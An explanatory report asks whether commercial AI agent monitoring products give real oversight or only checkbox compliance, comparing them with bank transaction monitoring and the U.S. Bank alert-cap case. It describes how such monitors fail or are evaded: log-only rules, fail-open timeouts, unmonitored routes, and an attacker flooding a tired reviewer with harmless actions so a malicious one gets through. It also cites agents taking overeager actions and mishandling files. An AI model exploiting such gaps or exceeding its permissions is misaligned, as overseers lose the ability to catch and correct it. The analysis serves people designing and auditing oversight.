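# Whether commercial AI agent monitoring tools provide real oversight or checkbox compliance

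## What agent monitoring products do and what would count as oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, with little or no human approval of each step. Agent monitoring products are software that organisations buy to record, score, flag or block what their agents do. Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, forecast that buyers would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026. Of that, $275 million would go to AI governance platforms, which include many of the products that record what agents do.

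Organisations may buy monitoring products to stop an agent from doing harm, or to have something to show an auditor, regulator or customer who asks how they control their agents. Oversight means that someone able to act learns of harmful behaviour in time and does act, which changes the outcome. Checkbox compliance means adopting a control mainly to show that it exists, whether or not it changes outcomes. Banks have faced this distinction for decades, because the law requires them to look for money laundering and most of them use software to do it.

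### An agent that pays suppliers

Companies already sell agents that handle supplier payments. The German business software company SAP offers one that takes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments, and another that assesses payment risk. Kiki Yunqi Zhang, a product marketer at the American finance software company Ramp, says the agent processes the invoices and the customer's team reviews them.

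Ordinary invoice fraud shows what could go wrong. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* (2026), a press release from a South African software reseller, gives the example of a supplier that usually bills about R12,000 (rand) a month and then submits an invoice for R96,000. The invoice may have the right order number and familiar line items but come from a hijacked email account. The release also cites an Association for Financial Professionals survey in which 76% of US organisations reported attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025.

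Finance departments traditionally guard against this by splitting the work. One employee adds the supplier, another approves the invoice and a third releases the money, so a fraud has to get past several people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, the accounting system and payments can combine those separate controls under a single identity. Whatever monitors that identity then has to do some of the checking that employees used to do on one another.

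### Recording, scoring and blocking

Record-keeping products document which agents exist and which rules apply to them. Credo AI, one of the better-known makers, keeps a registry with a card for each agent that lists its purpose, tools, data sources and guardrails. It also sells "policy packs" for the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and SOC 2 (an audit framework for security controls). According to the entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, these packs turn laws and standards into assessment requirements and report templates. For the payment agent, this produces a file listing its owner, its permissions and the evidence someone has attached to each rule, but the file does not affect how the agent handles the R96,000 invoice.

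Products that show and score behaviour get closer to what an agent actually does. LangSmith, from the software company LangChain, displays each step of an agent's run, such as opening an email, extracting an amount, looking up a supplier record and requesting a payment. A second AI model can score live runs, and the product can alert whoever is on call. This monitoring runs alongside the agent, and LangChain's *Know what your agents are really doing* assures customers that if LangSmith has an incident, the agent "keeps running normally". That is good for reliability, but it also means that payments continue while nobody can watch them.

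Recording what agents do is far more common than evaluating it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people in November and December 2025. Of these, 89% had some means of observing their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps, but only 37% evaluated live behaviour. Most respondents worked in technology and chose to answer a vendor's open survey, so these percentages may be higher than in business generally. The choice of sample is less likely to explain the gap between observing and evaluating, because the same people answered both questions.

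Blocking products stand between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against written rules before letting it through. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives an example similar to supplier payments. A rule permits refunds under $1,000, so the gateway allows a $500 request and denies a $2,000 one. It also denies any request that no rule permits.

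Buyers can run the same rules without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a mode in which the software logs what a rule would have decided but does not act on the request. The mode can be set for a single rule or for the whole engine, and the engine's setting takes precedence. If an administrator attaches the engine in log-only mode, a refund limit can therefore be listed as active without blocking any refunds.

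Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming, lets the buyer connect an outside monitor. Each time an agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the user's recent messages, the outputs of earlier tools and the proposed inputs, and the monitor decides whether to allow or block the tool. Microsoft's preview documentation gives the monitor one second to respond. If no answer comes in that time, the agent by default "assumes approval and continues", as Microsoft's announcement of the feature puts it, though an administrator can choose to block the tool instead.

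Many makers now sell all of these functions together. Agent 365, which Microsoft (2026) put on general sale in May at $15 per user a month, keeps an inventory of agents, observes them and applies controls. Comparison tables do little to distinguish these bundles. The table in *Best 10 Agentic AI Governance Solutions (2026)* (Witts, 2026) scores ten products on five functions and has "Yes" in all fifty cells. The reviews below the table show more differences between the products. According to its review, Arthur has guardrails that flag risky behaviour, but customers must build the blocking into their own applications. Credo AI lists its integration with gateways for enforcement as planned.

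### The chain that banks use

Banks use transaction monitoring software to check transactions against rules or models for signs of money laundering. One such sign is a series of cash deposits that each fall just short of the amount the bank must report automatically. When something matches, the software raises an alert, a notice that an event may need review. An investigator opens the alert, studies the customer's history and either closes the matter or takes it further. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR), called a suspicious transaction report in many countries. American banks file theirs with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. Law enforcement officers can search the reports, and some lead to a case.

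The bank's investigator knows the account but cannot arrest anyone, while the officers who can make arrests see only what the bank chose to write down. US rules normally give a bank 30 days from detecting the suspicious facts to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), so a SAR seldom stops the transaction that prompted it.

The chain is shorter for the payment agent. A request to a tool takes the place of the transaction, and an employee of the buyer takes the place of the investigator. The buyer can hold the payment or cut off the agent's access itself, without involving the police. An alert about an agent is therefore more likely to change something than an alert about a bank customer, provided that someone at the buyer is responsible for acting on it.

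### Measuring a monitor

A made-up example helps distinguish the standard measures. Suppose a company's agents make 1,250 payments in a month. The monitor checks 1,000 of them, and the other 250 go through a card account that nobody connected to it. Of the 1,000 checked payments, 10 are fraudulent. The monitor raises 20 alerts, 8 of them for real frauds. The 250 unmonitored payments include 5 more frauds.

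| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of relevant activity that reaches the monitor at all | 1,000 of 1,250 payments (80%) |
| Base rate | How common real problems are among monitored events | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| False positive | An alert on harmless activity | 12 of the 20 alerts |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless events that trigger an alert | 12 of 990 (1.2%) |
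| Precision | Share of alerts that concern real problems | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Recall | Share of real problems that trigger an alert | 8 of the 10 monitored frauds (80%), or 8 of all 15 (53%) |

The maker of this monitor could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1.2% even though most of its alerts are false, and precision falls further as fraud becomes rarer. Recall can also be misleading, because the maker measures it only on the events the product received and gets 80%. The company also lost money on payments the product never received. Recall is 53% when those are included, and that is the figure that matters to the company.

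Recall is also the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because someone has to know which problems the monitor missed. AWS advises customers to calculate precision and recall on a set of examples with known answers. If they have no such set, AWS suggests sampling from the high, middle and low scores and classifying the samples by hand.

### What would have happened with the tool off

None of these measures shows whether a monitor is useful, because an accurate alert can still change nothing. The definition of oversight requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the tool had been off. In the case of the R96,000 invoice, the monitor passes if someone holds the money because of the alert and the payment would otherwise have gone through. It fails if the payment goes through anyway, or if a clerk would have phoned the supplier without the alert.

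A monitor can make this kind of difference only if several steps succeed in sequence, and the makers' own documents show where each can fail.

Oversight requires a monitoring tool to capture the agent's activity. AWS's rules apply only to traffic through AWS's gateway, so they don't cover an agent that pays through another connection. Microsoft's outside check skips the older type of agent that Microsoft calls "classic". Inventories can help find agents that monitoring would otherwise miss, and Agent 365 includes tools for finding those that employees have installed on their own machines without telling anyone.

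Then the monitor has to flag the problem, and someone competent has to look. Microsoft's security product Defender can block a suspicious request from an agent and alert the security staff. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender still blocks requests if nobody has switched on a certain connector, but the alerts do not appear in the portal where those staff work. Even if someone looks, they may not recognise the problem. An engineer on call for slow responses may look at the R96,000 payment and see a successful run, with the right tool, valid inputs and no error, while somebody who knows the supplier would see the problem at once.

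Figures about human review can also mislead. Ramp reports that its agents issued 90,000 approval recommendations and that customers accepted 90% of them. That rate is equally consistent with staff carefully checking good recommendations and with staff clicking "accept" to clear the queue.

The person monitoring an agent must also be able to intervene before the harm is done. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), a marketing article from a market research firm, reports that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent once it is running. If that figure is even roughly right, many alerts go to people who cannot stop the agent.

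Finally, the review has to lead to a change in the system. If a reviewer stops the R96,000 payment and does nothing else, the agent will handle the next such invoice the same way. Someone has to correct the supplier's bank details, narrow the agent's permissions or add a rule requiring a phone call when an amount is far from the usual one.

The losses along the way add up quickly. Take the 15 frauds in the example. Ten reach the monitor and 8 of those trigger alerts. Suppose that a competent person examines 6 of the 8 and that in 3 of those cases the money has not yet left. The share of frauds stopped is then

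10/15 × 8/10 × 6/8 × 3/6 = 3/15, or 20%.

Each fraction counts only the cases that remain after the previous step. The first is 67%, lower than the 80% coverage in the table, because the frauds in the example are more common on the unmonitored route. If the company's bank would have queried one of the 3 payments anyway, the monitor's own contribution is 2 frauds in 15, about 13%. A product's advertised recall of 80% can be accurate even when its contribution is this small.

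A buyer can't observe the same month both with and without a rule in force, so the comparison always involves some estimation. AWS's log-only mode comes unusually close to making it directly. It counts what AWS calls decision flips, the requests whose outcome a rule would have changed if it had been enforced. A buyer can't tell from that count whether the requests were harmful or whether a person would have caught them later.

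### Symbolic compliance and the ritual of audit

Sociologists studied controls that exist mainly for show long before anyone sold them for AI agents. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace the spread of equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules after US civil rights legislation. The law forbade discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do, and it constrained procedures more than results. Employers responded by creating structures that were easy to recognise as compliance. It was hard to tell from outside whether an equal opportunity office changed who got hired. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, and that organisations' own idea of compliance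 thus became part of what the law meant.

*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, is about the great growth of auditing in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors cannot inspect every classroom or hospital ward, so they examine the organisation's own systems for controlling its work. Organisations learn to produce the documents, indicators and signatures that such an examination needs. Everyone involved takes comfort from the result, even if no one has checked the quality of the teaching or nursing.

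Both accounts fit part of the market for agent monitoring. Policy packs provide report templates. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) attributes demand largely to regulation and recommends tools that provide "the audit-ready documentation regulators now expect". Even good advice to buyers can focus on documents. *AI governance tools* (Shinners, 2026) tells buyers to pick one change in a control's status and ask each vendor for the evidence behind it, who approved it and when. A vendor that cannot produce this, Shinners writes, "is selling compliance documents". He is a sales executive at Modulos, one of the 31 vendors in his guide, but the request is sensible. Power would object that these records can be flawless even when somebody has left the control, such as a refund limit, in log-only mode, and certificates raise the same problem.

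The evidence that governance products work is weak if the test is what would change if the tool were switched off. Gartner surveyed 360 organisations and found that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. But organisations that already take governance seriously are probably more likely to buy platforms, and that alone could explain the figure.

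However, whether a product provides oversight or checkbox compliance depends more on what the buyer does with it than on whether it keeps records or blocks actions. A blocking product changes nothing if nobody enforces its rules. Edelman allowed that symbolic structures can acquire substance, for instance when the people hired to staff an office take its purpose seriously. Similarly, a registry bought for an audit may reveal a payment agent that nobody in finance knew about, and somebody may then remove its access to the bank.

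### Hard cases

A log that nobody reads until after an accident fails the test for that accident, since the money would have been lost with or without it. But flight recorders are logs of this sort, and few people would call them a formality. They work because investigators have a duty to read them after a crash, and because regulators and manufacturers can then change every other aircraft of the type. A log of the payment agent's actions can serve the same purpose only if someone has the job of reading it after a loss and the authority to change what the agent may do.

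A monitor that never fires is harder to judge, because nothing may have gone wrong or the monitor may be broken. A monitor that affected no payments during a quiet month can still be useful, just as a smoke detector is useful in a month without a fire. The comparison therefore has to include problems that could plausibly arise as well as those that did, and a monitor's silence needs investigating. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* provides a phrase that the company's monitor will always block, so that a customer can type it in to check the connection. This is useful for confirming that a block reaches the agent, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a fraudulent invoice. To find that out, the buyer would need a planted test, which is a harmless imitation of a real problem.

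Some controls work only because people believe in them. An employee who thinks that software examines every invoice may decide not to submit a false one, even if the software is only a logo on the login page. The test for oversight should therefore be whether outcomes would change if the company switched the tool off without telling anyone, because the definition requires that someone learns of the harm and acts. In this example employees would still believe in the software and outcomes would stay the same, so its detection was contributing nothing. Fraud may rise if the company announces the shutdown, but that would reflect the loss of belief. Deterrence by reputation can be worth money to a company, though it lasts only until the first person gets away with something and tells a colleague.

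A tool that blocks everything is the opposite extreme. It makes an enormous difference to outcomes and has perfect recall, because it stops every fraudulent payment, but it also stops every payment to a legitimate supplier. The company could get the same result for free by not running the agent. A fair comparison has to count the harmless payments a tool stops as well as the harmful ones. By that measure, a total block provides no oversight, because it treats the R96,000 invoice the same as the usual R12,000 one. AWS's gateway, with rules enforced, denies every request until someone writes a rule that permits one, so each buyer starts from a total block and has to decide what to allow.

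## Why rare problems produce floods of false alarms

Once a buyer has decided what its agents may do, the monitor must pick out a few harmful actions from many harmless ones. In the payments example above, 1% of checked payments were fraudulent and 40% of alerts flagged real fraud. Across everything a company's agents do, harmful actions are probably much rarer than 1%, and that rarity alone is enough to fill a review queue with false alarms.

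### Precision at low base rates

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Of N monitored events, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags a share r of them, which makes rbN true alerts. The other (1 − b)N events are harmless, and the monitor flags a share f of those. Precision is true alerts divided by all alerts, so N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

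Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of its alerts are for harmful actions.

If the company's reviewers can handle 2,000 alerts a day, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.2% without any loss of recall. Even then, precision is under 0.5%.

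| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Better recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall would add only one true alert a day. The ratio of true alerts to false ones is b/(1 − b) × r/f. The monitor determines only the second factor, r/f, which is 90 here, so a flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 90. But those odds start at 1 to 99,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 1,100.

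People often overlook the base rate when they judge a test. INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), an article by Govind Nair, gives the standard example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is 99% accurate. If the test is that accurate for both the sick and the healthy, only half of its positive results are correct. If the same test were applied to the agents above, about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

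Nair advises banks to divide customers into similar groups so that they know where the base rate is high. The same approach can help with agents. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful actions are among the 20,000 that move money or change permissions. If the company ran the same monitor on only those 20,000, it would get about 7 true alerts and 200 false ones, a precision of 3.5%, but it would miss the 2 harmful actions outside that group.

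### What banks find in their alerts

The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, surveyed 19 of its member banks in 2018 for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept records of law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one follow-up for every 625 alerts.

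That is only a rough guide. Several alerts can lead to one SAR, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report may be well above 4%. The follow-up figure excludes banks that kept no records. The institute also considers the reporting rules outdated, which gave it a reason to publicise low numbers.

Counting follow-ups also misses some uses of the reports, because officers can search the database without contacting the bank. FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, and its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 2.5 million searches with the bureau's own search tool that year. The review also links 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime to SARs or to routine reports of large cash transactions. According to the IRS (2026), nearly 80% of new cases at its criminal investigation arm had a main subject associated with SARs.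 GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) notes that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports were, so these figures can't be turned into a success rate for the banks.

Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' cases in 2025 began with a bank's filing. Anthony (2026) estimates the number at about 275 in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critical article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Most of the 28.7 million reports in his title are notices of large cash transactions, but even counting only the 4.8 million SARs, about one in 17,000 started a case. The estimate covers a single agency, and FinCEN gives no comparable number for the FBI. Anthony concludes that the reports mostly help after someone has noticed a crime. If so, the SAR database works more like the flight recorder described in the previous section than like an alarm.

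Figures from other countries are similar. Redhead, who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, drew on published surveys and 63 interviews for *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021), a working paper for the research institute of the payments network Swift. He found that 70–95% of alerts were false, that 2–10% led to a report, and that authorities could immediately use fewer than 10% of the reports. Like the industry, he calls the first figure the "false positive rate", but it is the share of alerts that are false, so precision was 5–30%.

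The gap between the two measures is even wider for banks than in the payments example. Redhead puts reports at under 0.005% of monitored transactions. If one alert in 25 becomes a report, as in the American survey, banks flag at most about 0.125% of transactions. Their false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.12%, even though 96% of their alerts are false.

Banks also struggle to learn which alerts were correct. A customer who loses money to fraud phones the bank, but "launderers don't leave a calling card", as one of Redhead's interviewees put it. Banks therefore usually count an alert as true if their own investigator thought the activity suspicious enough to report. Companies that run agents will have the same difficulty with some harms. A supplier who doesn't receive a payment will complain, but nobody may ever notice that an agent copied a customer list to the wrong place.

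### Machine learning and the cases nobody counted

Software makers often present machine learning as the remedy. The software learns from past cases which transactions look suspicious, rather than applying fixed rules. Vendors and compliance staff told Redhead that this could cut false positives by 40–50%, though he describes most of the evidence as anecdotal. Even if it did halve false positives, a bank where 95 of every 100 alerts are false would still get about 48 false alerts for every 5 true ones, so about 90% of its alerts would be false.

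Any monitor can produce fewer false alarms by flagging less, so a buyer also needs to know how many real cases it stops catching. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), Naser Eddin, Bono and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto tested a model on real banking data. It could remove 80% of false positives while keeping over 90% of true positives. On the 100 alerts above, that would raise precision from 5% to about 19%. But the model only ranks alerts that the bank's rules have already raised. If the rules catch half of all laundering, a bank that uses the model will catch about 45%.

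A model built for DNB, a Norwegian bank, has a similar drawback. It reduced manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, a 2025 review of compliance technology. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), who developed the model, also found that training only on reported cases, without the alerts that investigators closed, can worsen results.

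The "suspicious cases" in such tests are usually the ones that somebody at the bank noticed. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), these labels go wrong when investigators flag transactions merely out of caution or close cases they should have pursued, and when the old system misses suspicious transactions. *Towards Federated Graph Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (2019) cites a 20–30% cut in false positives, measured against what existing methods had found. In such a test, if the new model spots a launderer the old rules missed, that counts as a false positive. Banks can get some idea of what they miss from below-threshold testing, in which staff review a sample of events that fell just short of an alert.

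HSBC makes a stronger claim for the system it developed with Google. *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the system finds two to four times as much financial crime, with 60% fewer false positive cases. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, repeats the figures with the footnote "As measured by HSBC". A bank can't achieve both improvements just by moving a threshold, so the new system probably does rank customers better than the old one did. HSBC's definition of crime is less clear. O'Donogue (2025), in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, quotes the bank's head of financial crime risk models as saying that it finds more than twice as many suspicious activity reports (SARs). But SARs also increase when investigators become more willing to file them, for instance because they fear blame. Comparing two systems also can't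 reveal laundering that both missed.

The best precision comes from a very small trial. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three analysts used it for a month, and the share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%. Other banks may not see the same result, because the old rules in this trial were already far more precise than the ones Redhead describes.

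*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) argues that filing suspicious activity reports more efficiently "does not necessarily reduce financial crime", and that court-confirmed laundering cases are too rare to train a model on. It therefore uses claims at Fremtind, a Norwegian insurer, that involved both suspected fraud and suspected laundering. Fremtind can refuse to pay such a claim, so there is an outcome to measure.

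### The case for tolerating false alarms

Some people in the industry think banks worry too much about false positives. *Are You Too Negative About False Positives?*, an article from the research and advisory firm Datos Insights, argues that missing fewer real cases means accepting more false alarms. Sanctions screening teams accept models whose alerts are 99.5% false because letting even one sanctioned person do business with the bank is serious. Fraud teams budget for some losses, so they can tolerate more misses and review fewer alerts.

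Any single monitor has to trade false alarms against missed problems. Anthropic, an AI company, found this in the software that screens commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that flags anything doubtful and a slower check that reconsiders what the filter flagged. The slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The figures for overeager actions come from only 52 real cases.

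A monitor with a precision of 0.09% can still be worth running if the harm it prevents is serious enough. If each of the 10,009 daily alerts in the example takes five minutes to review and a reviewer costs $50 an hour, the company needs about 104 full-time reviewers and spends about $42,000 a day, or $4,600 for each harmful action it catches. That would be a good price if a typical catch were the deletion of a customer database, but far too much if it were an email to the wrong colleague.

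Datos Insights adds that false alarms can reveal that a customer has moved or retired, and that they give new investigators practice at telling normal activity from suspicious activity. The value of that practice is doubtful. Redhead found that banks often staff the first level of review with new graduates in cheap locations, and that the work becomes so routine that their sensitivity to risk declines over time. A former investigator told him it was "like drinking from a fire hose", with managers watching volume and throughput. This loss of sensitivity also weakens the cost calculation, which assumes that reviewers examine the last alert of the day as carefully as the first.

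### When more escalation makes oversight worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if reviewers get tired. Turan, an independent researcher, considers a guard that gives each action of an agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches their capacity. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

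reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable at the 25th action, 60% reliable at the 45th and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. With a lower threshold, the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer misses more.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions he had labelled by hand, most of them deliberately hard to judge. For each capacity, he looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

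| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A company could make its agents less safe by sending more of their actions to a human reviewer, and an attacker could exploit this. In another simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. A cautious guard that escalated 88% of the harmless actions sent the reviewer 44 of the first 50, and the malicious action then got through about 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attacker needed roughly 100 harmless actions before the attack began to work.

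Turan says that the result follows from the fatigue he assumed, and that he did not test it on people. His data also differ greatly from a company's normal traffic, because 83 of the 125 actions were ones a person should approve or block. The benefit of escalating less also depends on the guard. If its scores were no better than chance, the actions it withheld from the reviewer would be as likely to be dangerous as any others. Escalating everything would then be best, because even a tired reviewer catches one in five dangerous actions.

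Reviewers may not agree on what counts as a false alarm. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three reviewer roles. In the "pragmatic" role it called 87 of them safe, and in the "cautious" role it called 45 safe. Human reviewers might differ less, but a company still has to decide whose judgment to use before it can measure precision.

### How people answer agents' permission requests

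Coding agents ask users for permission before running certain commands, so users face the same task as someone working through a queue of alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Like Ramp's 90% acceptance rate, the figure is weak evidence on its own, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if harmful requests were rare.

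Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. Still, their decline over a session is the kind of fatigue that Turan assumed. Their starting point was much worse, though. Turan's reviewer catches everything when fresh, while Anthropic's testers missed five in six, so rest breaks and shorter queues would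 not have prevented most of their misses.

If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the 9 true alerts in the example, the company would stop about one of its 10 harmful actions a day, even though the monitor flags 90% of them. Reviewers would probably do better than that, because an alert warns them that something may be wrong.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they pay little attention to these requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others).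 Wu and colleagues suspected this was because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. The sample was not representative, and the survey relied on self-reported habits.

Many users bypass permission requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of the company's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

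People may approve more partly because they have learned what their agent does well. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users approved more automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches the whole task and steps in when it goes wrong may be supervising better than someone who answers every request. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

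The content of requests matters as well as their number, because some give the user almost nothing to judge. A user who sees the command "python3 setup.py" cannot tell what the script will do, and such uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 file reports. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of them may reject a plan because they want a different design, but they must have read it to know that.

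## Alert limits and activity that is never monitored

A company can send its tired reviewers fewer alerts by improving its monitor, or by limiting how many alerts the monitor raises and how much activity it checks. Two large American banks relied on limits for years, and their monitoring software worked as configured. Both banks later admitted the details in settlements, which left an unusually full record of what they missed and who knew.

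### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring product called Searchspace in 2004. The system scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, and it also ran queries, which were rules that looked for particular signs of laundering. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank ran 22 queries and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. It also fixed the number of alerts it took from the scores, and cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

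The bank set the caps to match the size of its staff. It had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period, and more than $340 billion in assets in 2012. An employee wrote in notes that the number of query alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this "a risk item."

A cap can sometimes help. In Turan's model, overloaded reviewers catch less, so a company with a fixed staff can do better by escalating less. But that depends on what the cap hides. U.S. Bank had a good idea of what its caps hid because, from 2007, it sampled the hidden events through below-threshold testing. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

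The large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts, so the events that U.S. Bank ignored were about 12 times as likely to lead to a report as the alerts those banks read. The comparison is rough because U.S. Bank tested only four queries and sampled close to the threshold, where suspicious activity is probably most common. Still, the bank had strong evidence that more investigators would find more suspicious activity.

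Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. According to the facts its parent company agreed on with the U.S. Department of Justice, the excuse recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. In the small sample behind that claim, fewer than half had done so. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because he knew the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

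Another setting blocked new query alerts on an account for 90 days after a query had raised one, however suspicious the later activity looked. A 2013 review of just three queries estimated that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The bank also chose which wire transfer alerts to investigate. In June 2013, its wire report flagged over 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

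An independent validation might have exposed all this. The OCC told the bank in 2008 that it had not properly validated Searchspace, and in 2010 that the person who had since validated it was too closely involved in running it. In 2013, the system's manager was still writing the validation himself. He asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The manager wrote that a proper validation would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

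The bank eventually reviewed six-month samples of its past activity, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs covering about $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of these reports to suppressed alerts. The bank filed about one SAR for every 11 new alerts, a much lower rate than in its below-threshold tests but more than twice the rate in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. It is unclear how much crime the reports would have stopped if filed on time. If law enforcement had followed up on 4% of them, the median in that survey, it would have made about 85 inquiries.

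U.S. Bank's parent agreed to forfeit $528 million in a settlement that also covered the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending scheme. The OCC imposed a $75 million penalty. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty but required only $70 million of it on top of the forfeiture. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. By the 2018 settlement, the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

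### Thresholds set by budget

The vendor is partly to blame for the caps, because it had recommended a fixed number of alerts when the bank installed Searchspace. But the bank kept that setting until 2013, even after its compliance staff had learned that it was out of line with industry standards. A new head of anti-money laundering then ordered an end to the limit. The bank replaced it with a score threshold chosen to produce about the same 500 alerts a month, and kept the caps on queries until 2014.

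The OCC bears some of the fault. It had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to its staffing levels, and in 2008 and 2010 it received documents that contained monthly alert targets and below-threshold results, but it took no formal action until October 2015. However, bank officials had avoided disclosing that staffing determined the caps, even when examiners asked about alert management. One official called the programme an effort to use "smoke and mirrors". Most of the fault therefore lies with the bank, as the buyer.

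A dashboard would not have revealed the problem, because it counts only the alerts a system raises and those investigators close, and events held back by a cap never become alerts. The only clue would have been how steady the total was. After the 2013 change, the scoring system still produced between 380 and 610 alerts a month.

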